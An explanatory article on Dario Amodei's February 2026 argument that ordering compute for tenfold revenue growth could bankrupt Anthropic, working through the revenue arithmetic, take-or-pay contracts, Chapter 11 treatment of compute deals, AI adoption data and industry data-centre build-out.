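# Dario Amodei's case for limiting Anthropic's spending on computing power, and the risk of bankruptcy

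## What Amodei said in February 2026

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models that it sells mainly to businesses. Like its competitors, it needs enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train these models and run them for customers. Its co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to match the best human experts within a few years and to earn trillions of dollars soon afterwards. But in early 2026 Anthropic was buying less compute than that forecast seemed to call for, and Amodei explained why in an interview released on 13 February. He said that if Anthropic bought enough compute to keep up with tenfold revenue growth every year, and the growth came a year late or turned out to be fivefold, the company would go bankrupt.

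### The remark and its condition

In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel first got Amodei to estimate when there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's term for AI that matches top human experts across most fields and runs in very many copies. Amodei gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

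Patel thought this was inconsistent with the way Anthropic spent money. Two months earlier, Amodei had presented his company as the responsible one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that he suggested at the New York Times DealBook Summit that some AI companies were taking on too much risk. But a machine that can do everything a Nobel Prize winner can do has a market worth trillions. Patel argued that anyone who expects one within three years should want the biggest data centre they can get, and that caution looks rational only for someone who expects to wait longer.

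Amodei replied that the two views were consistent. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue would follow. It might take one year, two, or even five, although he doubted it would take five. A company has to order its data centres before it knows how long the revenue will take to arrive.

Amodei then described a hypothetical purchase of computing power. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that trend continued, it would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. On that assumption, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, which Amodei counted as $5 trillion in total. But if revenue came to $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could keep him from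 bankruptcy "if I buy that much compute". A hedge is a financial position that pays out when a bet goes wrong. He said that being "off by a year in that rate of growth", or growing 5x in a year instead of 10x, would be enough to cause bankruptcy.

A little later he gave a second version of the argument, this time about when the technology would arrive. He said Anthropic had not signed for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 because nobody could produce that much, and because "you go bankrupt" if the country of geniuses comes in mid-2028 instead.

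These bankruptcies all depend on a hypothetical order for computing power, but headlines soon dropped that condition. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), Fortune's report on the interview, appeared on 14 February and quoted the words "if I buy that much compute" in the body of the story. In its full headline, however, Amodei warns that if growth forecasts are off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns One Wrong AI Bet Could Bankrupt The Company* (Gairola, 2026) followed two days later. Someone who read only the headlines would conclude that Anthropic, as it stood, was one disappointing year away from bankruptcy.

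Amodei said Anthropic had actually bought enough computing power to do well in "pretty strong upside worlds", though not enough to serve growth of a full 10x a year. He said things would have to go "pretty badly" before the company was in financial trouble. He spoke of supporting revenue in the hundreds of billions, not the trillions.

He would not give Anthropic's own figures, so listeners could not check this. His only hint came when Patel guessed ten gigawatts of data centres by 2027 or 2028, at about $100 billion a year, against a market of $200 billion. Amodei answered that "these numbers are too small". If he meant the compute as well as the market, even the cautious course would cost several times Anthropic's revenue at the time. He also said that Anthropic was buying an amount of compute comparable to the biggest players, while spending somewhat less than some of them, and complained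 in passing that certain rivals had not worked out their risks.

### Anthropic at the time

The interview came out one day after Anthropic (2026) announced, on 12 February, that it had raised $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion, which included the new money. Anthropic sold access to Claude through a programming interface, which let customers build the model into their own software. It also sold workplace subscriptions and Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Claude Code had been on general sale since May 2025 and already brought in more than $2.5 billion a year. More than 500 customers were spending at a rate above $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years before. Anthropic's customers included eight of the ten largest American companies by revenue.

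Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to about $100 million in 2023, to about $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025. It grew by "another few billion" in January 2026, and the annual rate was $14 billion according to the funding announcement. He said the curve "can't go on forever" and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. The 10x path in the bankruptcy example therefore extends the past trend and was not his central forecast, although he admitted that part of him wondered whether the trend would continue.

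Anthropic trained and ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which it largely rented from cloud providers, the companies that own the data centres. In November 2025 it also announced that it would spend $50 billion on American infrastructure, including new data centres in Texas and New York, as Matt O'Brien reported in the Associated Press's *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800 permanent jobs* (2025). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the project as the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly, and said the first sites were due to open during 2026, with the British company Fluidstack as developer. The $50 billion is one twentieth of what the purchase Amodei imagined would cost in a single year.

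At one trillion dollars a year, that purchase would have been about 136 times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on them that year and ended it with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. The figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw when Anthropic was later preparing to sell shares to the public.

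### The terms of the argument

Companies get compute by buying chips, leasing machines or data-centre space, or renting a cloud service, and the industry often measures it by the electricity the data centres can draw. Amodei put the cost of one gigawatt at $10–15 billion a year, so $1 trillion a year would buy about 67 to 100 gigawatts. He guessed that the entire industry would build 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027. On his numbers, Anthropic could not have placed the trillion-dollar order, so the example is best read as an illustration of the risk.

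Compute is mainly used for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Only inference brings in revenue directly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The figures come from the company's S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Amodei says the company fixes its total compute first, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research.

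Amodei's "$9-10 billion" is a run-rate, the kind of revenue figure Anthropic usually publishes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) explains the typical method, which is to multiply the most recent month's revenue by twelve. Booked revenue is what the company earned over the whole year, and it is far smaller when sales are rising steeply. If a company's run-rate grows at a constant rate from $1 billion at the start of January to $10 billion at the end of December, its revenue for the year is (10 − 1)/ln 10, or about $3.9 billion. Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, but its booked revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to the draft prospectus that Dina describes. The run-rate is a reasonable choice for Amodei's argument, since a bill that starts at the end of 2027 has to be paid out of what the company is earning by then.

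Lead time is the wait between ordering compute and being able to use it. Amodei put it at "a year or two", so in early 2026 he already had to decide how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027.

To get the capacity, a company signs a compute commitment, a contract to buy or lease compute in future years. Many are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. If a company commits to $10 billion a year and needs only $6 billion, it still owes $10 billion. Anthropic's draft prospectus, as Dina quotes it, describes such an obligation: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Anthropic's customers have not made similar commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out.

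The last term is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Amodei gave the example of a model that brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion in inference, a gross margin of 75%. If training it cost another $1 billion, the model has earned $2 billion overall. The company can still lose money, because it may be spending $10 billion on the next model at the same time. Amodei said that Anthropic had better margins than its rivals and called them the buffer between buying too much computing power and buying too little.

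### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument comes down to four premises.

1. Revenue growth is uncertain. Even someone who is right about when the technology arrives can be wrong by a year or more about when customers pay for it, and 5x growth is as believable as 10x.
2. A company must order compute one to two years ahead, before it knows which growth rate it will get.
3. The bill is fixed. When revenue disappoints, the company still owes what it signed for.
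4. A large enough gap between the bill and the revenue cannot be covered, whether from savings, from new investors or by any hedge.

Amodei stated the first two. He never stated the third, but his example depends on it, because a company that could cancel its order when growth slowed would have a bad year and carry on. The fourth is his claim that no force on earth could save the company. That claim depends on the words "large enough", since a business that has just raised $30 billion can clearly survive some shortfall.

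Amodei concluded that Anthropic should buy computing power for less growth than the trend suggested. A company that buys less will sometimes have to turn customers away, and Amodei said he accepted "some risk" of that because the company could recover from lost sales but not from bankruptcy.

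## How a one-year error turns into bankruptcy

How much less compute Anthropic should buy depends on how far its revenue could fall below a two-year forecast, and Amodei gave enough figures to work this out. In his example, run-rate revenue grows tenfold a year for two years, from $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company has ordered compute to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years.

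Amodei mentioned three ways the forecast could be wrong. Revenue could be $800 billion. Growth could come a year late, so that the company ends 2027 with the $100 billion it had expected to reach a year earlier. Or revenue could grow fivefold in each of the two years.

| What happens | Run-rate revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of the forecast | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
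| Amodei's $800 billion case | $800 billion | 80% | $200 billion a year |
| Growth comes one year late | $100 billion | 10% | $900 billion a year |
| Revenue grows 5x a year instead of 10x | $250 billion | 25% | $750 billion a year |

These cases differ greatly in size, though Amodei ran through them in a few sentences as if they were much the same. Revenue of $800 billion means growth of about 8.9x a year, or tenfold annual growth running five weeks late. Almost any two-year forecast will miss by that much. The other two cases leave the company with a quarter of its planned revenue or less.

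### How the error compounds

Suppose a company expects its revenue to multiply by G every year, the revenue actually multiplies by g, and the company has to order compute L years ahead. If revenue starts at R, the plan is R × G^L and the outcome is R × g^L. Dividing the outcome by the plan gives

actual revenue ÷ planned revenue = (g/G)^L

The starting revenue R cancels out, so the proportional error is the same for a small company as for a large one. When revenue grows 5x a year instead of 10x, g/G is one half, and the shortfall increases with the time between ordering compute and receiving it. If Anthropic could get compute one year after ordering it, it would have 50% of its planned revenue when the compute arrived. With a two-year wait, it would have 25%.

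If growth instead runs at the expected rate but comes d years late, revenue is R × G^(L−d), or G^(−d) of the plan. The lead time cancels out, so the shortfall depends only on the expected growth rate and the length of the delay. At the tenfold annual growth on Amodei's curve, a delay of one year leaves 10% of planned revenue, six months leaves 32%, and one month leaves 83%. An ordinary business that expects to grow by 20% a year would have to run a whole year late to fall to the same 83%.

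Growth of 5x a year would hardly count as a failure. Amodei told Patel that even a country of geniuses might bring "3-5x, or 10x, a year of growth" once revenue was in the hundreds of billions, and that no company had ever grown so fast at that size. If growth had fallen to 3x a year from the start of 2026, revenue after two years would be $90 billion by the formula, or 9% of the plan, which is slightly worse than the result of a full year's delay.

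### Revenue that keeps growing in 2028

The table compares a full year's bill with the run-rate on a single day. But the $1 trillion would fall due over the course of 2028, while revenue kept growing. If the run-rate starts the year at R and grows smoothly by a factor of g, the company takes in R(g − 1)/ln g over the year. The late company takes in 100 × 9/ln 10, or about $391 billion, which is $609 billion short of the bill. The company growing at 5x takes in 250 × 4/ln 5, or about $621 billion, which is $379 billion short. These figures leave out salaries and all other costs, so the real gaps would be wider.

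The correction makes much more difference to the $800 billion case, which is dangerous only if growth comes close to stopping. If revenue grew by only 54% during 2028, the company would take in $1 trillion over the year and could pay for its compute. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, the run-rate would pass $1 trillion in about five weeks. By then the company would be some $10 billion short, a third of what Anthropic had just raised.

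A smaller order changes the result for the other two cases. When Patel pressed him to buy more, Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more gains than $300 billion. With a $300 billion bill, both the late company and the company growing at 5x would take in more than they owed during 2028. The late company would start the year with revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion and be about $56 billion behind on its bill by late June. The company growing at 5x would be only about $3 billion behind at its worst point, in February. A business growing that fast has a reasonable chance of raising such sums. This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's choice to support "hundreds of billions, not trillions" of revenue.

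Even so, spending $300 billion a year would not be safe in every scenario he thought possible. If revenue tripled each year from the start of 2026, the company would take in about $164 billion in 2028, just over half of what it had to pay.

Amodei's example is also harsher than his own picture of a healthy AI company. It matches every dollar of expected revenue with a dollar of compute, so on the first day nothing is left for salaries even if the forecast is right. Later in the interview he described a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half goes to training, which leaves the company $50 billion. That company can cover its compute bill with two thirds of its expected revenue. If it expected $1 trillion, it would owe $667 billion a year, so revenue of $800 billion would leave a surplus. Over 2028, 5x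 growth would leave it about $45 billion short, and a year's delay about $276 billion short. The margins Amodei called a buffer would therefore cover the smallest miss and most of the 5x miss, but a one-year delay would still be a disaster.

### What counts as bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is a court proceeding for a debtor, and a company can be in serious financial trouble without entering it. The proceeding starts when the company files a petition, or when creditors who meet certain requirements file one against it, as U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* explains.

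A company has an accounting loss when its recorded costs are higher than its recorded revenue. Some of those costs involve no payment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion because the value of its stock rose and it had to revalue certain notes. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

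A company has negative cash flow when it pays out more cash than it takes in. A company with savings or willing investors can do this for years, and fast-growing ones often do. It is in danger when its cash runs out and it cannot pay its bills on time, a condition lawyers call cash-flow insolvency or equitable insolvency.

A company can also be insolvent because it owes more than it owns. Saavedra and Hopkins, on the law firm Weil's restructuring blog, call this the balance-sheet test, and the US Bankruptcy Code uses it to define insolvency for corporations. But when creditors try to force a company into bankruptcy and the company contests their petition, the cash-flow test applies, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2005). A company that has stopped paying its suppliers can therefore end up in court even if its assets are worth more than its debts.

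The company in Amodei's example runs out of cash. It is much harder to tell whether it would also fail the balance-sheet test, because its value depends on how fast people expect it to grow. Courts accept several methods of valuing a business, including discounted cash flow, which adds up the cash the business will probably produce and gives less weight to cash that arrives later. Saavedra and Hopkins describe a dispute over whether Heilig-Meyers was solvent, in which one expert found the company insolvent by more than $330 million and another found it solvent by about $218 million, as of the same date. The judge thought both experts had used accepted methods, did a separate valuation and decided that the company had been solvent. Experts would probably disagree far more about an AI company whose revenue might grow threefold or tenfold in the following year.

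### What Chapter 11 does to long-term contracts

An American company that files for bankruptcy but wants to stay in business would normally use Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. Its managers usually remain in charge, and it may borrow new money if the court approves. Creditors have to stop trying to collect earlier debts as soon as the case begins. The company then proposes a plan for paying its creditors, and those who would not be paid in full vote on it. Stockholders can lose their investment but not their other assets.

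Chapter 11 also gives the company a way out of its compute contracts. The law firm Troutman's *What Is Contract Rejection, When Does It Happen* (2023) defines an executory contract as one under which both sides still have material obligations. A five-year compute order is a clear example, since the supplier still has to provide the compute and the buyer still has to pay. Under section 365 of the Code, printed in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the company may keep or reject such a contract with the court's approval. To keep a contract on which it has missed payments, it must make those payments, or show that it soon will, and give adequate assurance that it will meet its remaining obligations.

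In *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract in bankruptcy has the same effect as breaching it outside bankruptcy. The supplier can claim damages, but it may receive only a fraction of them. Mondaq's *Understanding the Statutory Cap on Landlord Claims for Rejected Leases in Bankruptcy* explains that a landlord with a claim for a rejected lease has to wait until secured and priority creditors are paid in full, and then shares what is left with the other unsecured creditors.

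The Code also limits how much a landlord can claim. The limit is one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and the 15% portion cannot exceed three years. On a new five-year lease, 15% is nine months, so the landlord could claim one year's rent. If Amodei's $5 trillion were all rent on buildings under such leases, the landlords' claims would come to at most $1 trillion. A supplier of chips or cloud services could claim more because the limit applies only to landlords, so the size of the claims would depend heavily on the form of the compute contracts.

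Chapter 11 also gives the company some protection from its suppliers. They generally cannot end a contract merely because the company is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract allows it. Contracts to lend the company money are an exception, so a lender that has promised credit can reserve the right to withdraw it on those grounds, when the company most needs the money.

The company has little time to decide which leases to keep. Unless the court orders otherwise, it must resume paying for leased equipment, such as chips, starting with obligations that arise 60 days after the case formally begins. It has 120 days to keep or reject a building lease, and the court can add another 90.

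So if Anthropic had placed the trillion-dollar order, it could go bankrupt and still sell access to Claude, because it could reject most of the order and keep the compute that its customers were paying for. Amodei told Patel that a company that was off by a year would "destroy" itself, but bankruptcy law does not make that inevitable. He has a better case on business grounds, since he said elsewhere in the interview that an AI company that stops training new models falls behind and loses its customers. Anthropic would have to pay for a new model while its creditors voted on what to do with its money, and its competitors would not face that constraint.

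### Whether anything could save the company

Amodei overstates the danger when he says that no hedge on earth could save him in the $800 billion case. At worst, revenue would reach $800 billion and then stay flat, leaving the company $200 billion short every year, or $1 trillion over the five years of the contract. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash in October 2026 at $131 billion, which would cover about the first eight months of the shortfall. The company could also sell new shares. If investors valued it at five times its revenue, or $4 trillion, selling about 5% of the company would raise the first year's $200 billion. Investors paid about 27 times run-rate revenue in February 2026, although they would pay much less for a company that had stopped growing.

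Suppliers would also have a reason to help, because one that insisted on full payment could push the company into Chapter 11 and end up with an unsecured claim. A supplier would probably do better to accept 80% of the money and wait for the rest. A rescue would still be difficult, since the first year's gap alone is almost seven times what Anthropic raised in February. But investors have rescued weaker businesses than one with $800 billion of revenue, and if that revenue grew by 54% in 2028, the company wouldn't need a rescue.

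A company whose growth came a year late would begin the contract with a shortfall of $900 billion a year, and $131 billion would last it less than two months. It would need $609 billion to cover the shortfall over 2028. By comparison, Ma reports that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026.

A lender who knew that the growth was only a year late should still be willing to lend. On the tenfold curve, the company would take in about $3.9 trillion in 2029, enough to repay the loan several times over. But nobody could know this at the time, because revenue of $100 billion at the end of 2027 fits both a tenfold curve running a year late and steady growth of about 3.2x a year. The company would take in $391 billion in 2028 in the first case and about $188 billion in the second. A lender who guessed wrong could lose hundreds of billions of dollars.

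The company may be unable to raise money just when it needs it. Lenders and investors would be relying on its future growth to pay them back, so disappointing growth would both leave the company short of money and make them less confident in it. Amodei told Patel that AI companies with no revenue "couldn't raise money" or sign deals for more compute. In its S-1, quoted by Kahn, Anthropic warns that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, although it also expects its growth rate to decline.

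A company can reduce the risk before it signs a contract for compute by paying for the right to cancel. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes a contract with SpaceX under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left, it would pay about $3.75 billion during the notice period, compared with as much as $45 billion over the full term. But SpaceX can leave too, perhaps when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most. Anthropic can also ask its customers for commitments. Kahn reports that it has been offering them lower prices for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, and that in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That would cover about four days of a $1 trillion annual compute bill.

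A financial hedge for the whole order would be far harder to buy. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a one-year delay was 20%. A fair price for insurance that paid out $609 billion would then be about $122 billion. Anthropic would have to pay this around the time it placed the order, in 2026, when its revenue for the year would be only about $39 billion even with tenfold growth. The seller would also need $609 billion on hand in a year when AI revenue had disappointed. Chipmakers and cloud companies would have the strongest interest in keeping Anthropic solvent, but they would probably be losing money for the same reason.

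## Why revenue may arrive later than the technology

Amodei argues for ordering less compute as a hedge because nobody knows when an AI company's revenue will arrive, so the company can't time its order to match. The technology has to arrive first, and then customers have to adopt it and pay for it. Amodei called this second step diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy after it exists.

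### Two forecasts and the dates they imply

Amodei told Patel that the country of geniuses had a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to possible disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and the other half to doubt about whether AI would master work that is hard to check. He was almost certain that it would master tasks a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs, but slightly less sure about planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

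His other forecast gave about even odds that the technology would take only one to three years. Together, the two forecasts imply a 40% chance that it takes between three and ten years. That is hard to reconcile with his remark, a few minutes later, that there was only "a little uncertainty on the technical side". Given those odds, a company should be careful with five-year orders even if customers will pay as soon as the technology arrives.

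Amodei allowed one, two or at most five more years for the trillions in revenue to follow. Counting from early 2026, his numbers give these dates:

| Technology arrives | Trillions one year later | Two years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Early 2029 | Early 2030 | Early 2031 | Early 2034 |

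The trillion-dollar order in Amodei's example would start at the end of 2027, and even in the fastest case in the table, revenue reaches the trillions only after that. The order would pay off only if the technology came early and the revenue followed almost immediately, which he said was not guaranteed. Someone could therefore fully share his optimism about the technology and still decide against the order.

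### Why customers take time

Amodei's main example was Claude Code, which a programmer can install and use straight away. But in a large company, lawyers have to approve it and security and compliance staff have to check it first. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Old software may also need rewriting before the AI can work with it, and although the AI can do the rewriting, somebody has to ask it to.

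For these reasons, Amodei said, a start-up will adopt a new product many months before a large company that sells food. Even so, big companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and some were skipping steps in their purchasing process. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

He also said that even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, companies would have to manufacture the drugs and get regulators to approve them. It took a year and a half to get COVID vaccines out to everyone, he said, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. He called polio the most difficult case and did not expect most of the economy to be so slow.

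The medical examples support his argument less well than the office ones. A slow purchasing department directly delays an AI company's sales. Patients may wait years for a cure, but a drug company pays for AI while it is doing the research, long before it can sell the drug. The wait affects AI revenue only indirectly, by limiting how much the drug company can spend on research that will earn nothing for years.

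### Patel's objections

Patel suspected that "diffusion" was an excuse people made when a model couldn't do the job. He said AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they learn, and an employer who has tested one copy knows what the next will be like. Hiring a person is riskier and more trouble, yet employers pay people about $50 trillion a year in wages.

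Amodei answered that large companies still took months to adopt Claude Code, even though it was already useful and easy to install. But companies cut corners in their purchasing because Claude Code was more compelling than what Anthropic had sold them before, and they would presumably cut more for a country of geniuses. In *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) write that if AI stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more customers took up the existing models. If they are right, slow diffusion is a real reason for revenue to arrive later than the technology.

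Patel then argued that the AI might not need willing customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want the geniuses, he said, the geniuses would "start their own company". Amodei replied that clinical trials would speed up, though again not infinitely. This is a fair answer for a drug company, but a trading firm could start earning much sooner. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to the podcaster, says in the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the trading firm Jane Street makes far more money from using AI models than Anthropic makes in profit from selling them. An AI company that did its own trading could keep those gains, although thousands of copies of the same trader would soon be competing with one another. A software company founded by AI would still have to sell to the same slow purchasing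 departments.

There was little sign of AI running businesses by the end of 2026. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that companies' use of AI is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, like their other spending. AI that worked without human direction would presumably keep running at weekends. But Patel was asking about a technology that did not exist yet, so this evidence can't settle the question.

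Patel also suggested that the geniuses could work on improving AI. Amodei, who believes that research compute has diminishing returns, asked how much more a company would gain by spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel said. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

That reply works only if the revenue is late. If it comes on time, the competitor has more than three times as much compute as Anthropic, just when compute is most valuable. Anthropic is better protected by the fact that nobody could buy that much compute. Amodei estimates that everything the industry built in 2027 would cost $300–600 billion a year. A bolder competitor could still take a larger share of the available compute. Dylan Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to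 take 40–50% of the compute added worldwide in 2027.

Patel returned to his opening objection and said that Amodei's caution suited someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei said that was not his view and that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and the trillions follow two years later. This conflicts with the five-year delay he had allowed for earlier, which would postpone the trillions until 2033.

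Dwarkesh Patel was still unconvinced in March, when he discussed the exchange with Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Some listeners had mocked Dwarkesh for urging the head of a huge company to gamble. He said he had only meant that Amodei's statements were inconsistent, because a data centre of geniuses within five years should earn "trillions upon trillions".

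The arithmetic supports Amodei on this point. If someone expected Anthropic to take ten years to grow from $10 billion of revenue to $1 trillion, they would be expecting growth of about 58% a year and revenue of $25 billion after two years. They would not buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions of revenue, as Amodei said he was doing. His purchases look small only compared with what tenfold annual growth would require.

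His forecast for 2030 doesn't require tenfold annual growth either. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the generative AI industry's run-rate revenue at about $175 billion in June 2026. To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, that revenue would have to double each year. Amodei could therefore be right about the trillions, and a company that had bought compute for tenfold annual growth could still go bankrupt before the revenue arrived.

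### How quickly companies adopted AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from AI use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. That is an increase of about 42% in eleven months.

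Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates from this survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. This does not necessarily contradict what Amodei said about start-ups, because most small businesses are very different from technology start-ups, and a large company can answer yes if a single department uses AI. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

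Many companies that use AI have seen little change so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

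An AI company's revenue depends more on how much each customer spends than on how many customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards. In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's business customers paid for AI, but 1% of businesses supplied 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in that top group spent $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with a median of $16.32 across all firms.

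These companies can all buy the same models, so the gap fits Amodei's view that most customers have barely started. It also fits Patel's suspicion, because the models may be better at programming than at the work the median company does. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Other uses seem able to catch on quickly, though. Customer-support teams' share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

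Growth was slowing by the autumn. Kharazian found that AI spending rose by only 1.65% in October. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses that use Stripe. Their revenue grew at an annual rate of about 80% in the 13 weeks to 8 November, down from 140% a few months earlier. If the whole industry kept growing at 80% a year, its revenue would rise from $175 billion to about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2029. That would nearly match Amodei's forecast, but it would ruin any company that had ordered compute for tenfold growth.

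### How much compute the industry could build

Amodei also argued that the industry as a whole was already building for the future he predicted. He estimated that it would build 10–15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and that the amount would roughly triple each year. At his price of $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, the totals are:

| Year | Built that year | Yearly cost of that capacity | Built since the start of 2026 | Yearly cost of all of it |
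|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $100–225 billion | 10–15 GW | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $300–600 billion | 40–55 GW | $400–825 billion |
| 2028 | 100 GW | $1–1.5 trillion | 140–155 GW | $1.4–2.3 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 GW | $3–4.5 trillion | 440–455 GW | $4.4–6.8 trillion |

Patel had said that Amodei should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. Running all the capacity in the table for the whole of each year would cost between $6.3 trillion and $10.2 trillion over the four years. Amodei therefore had some grounds for telling Patel that he was "getting exactly what you predict", although these totals cover every company and Patel was asking about Anthropic.

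Dylan Patel's estimates from August start higher than Amodei's and grow more slowly. He expected the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, for a total of 150, almost the same as Amodei's total for those years. But Amodei's figure for the capacity added in 2029 is 300 gigawatts, more than four times what Patel expected for 2028, and Patel thought the makers of chip-making equipment would take years to expand.

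Borrowing was a smaller obstacle, at least for orders of the size Anthropic was placing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the building programme Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, but most of them wanted a richer company to share the risk. Of the $34.5 billion they committed for chips, $30 billion came with a promise from the chip company Broadcom to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion without that promise, and 5.75% on most of the rest.

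### Tenfold revenue on threefold compute

If a company's revenue grows tenfold each year while its compute only triples, it has to earn about 3.3 times as much from each unit of compute after one year, 11 times as much after two, and 37 times as much after three.

Anthropic's planned capacity makes tenfold revenue growth harder to sustain in 2027. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, gives Anthropic's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. If revenue grew tenfold each year, revenue per megawatt would go from about $7 million at the end of 2025 to $20 million a year later and $105 million at the end of 2027. It would rise fivefold in 2027 because revenue would grow tenfold while capacity less than doubled. Dylan Patel put the most that Anthropic had earned at $50 million per megawatt, but he counted only the compute that served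 customers, while the $105 million is an average that also includes the compute used for training.

In a July 2026 essay, *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel names three ways to close the gap. An AI company can raise its margins, use more of its compute to serve customers, or benefit from a rise in the price of compute.

He thinks Anthropic's gross margin went from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% on its Fable models in 2026. At a 40% margin, a dollar spent on inference brings in $1.67 of revenue, and at 80% it brings in $5. This tripling would cover nearly one year of the gap. Covering a second year the same way would require a margin of 94%, and a third year 98%. Patel finds even a margin in the mid-90s "quite crazy", since customers can go to a competitor whose model is almost as good.

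A company can raise revenue by shifting compute from training to serving customers, but only for a while. If it uses half of its compute for inference instead of a quarter, its revenue doubles at the same prices. It can double revenue once more by using all of its compute for inference, but then it has stopped training new models.

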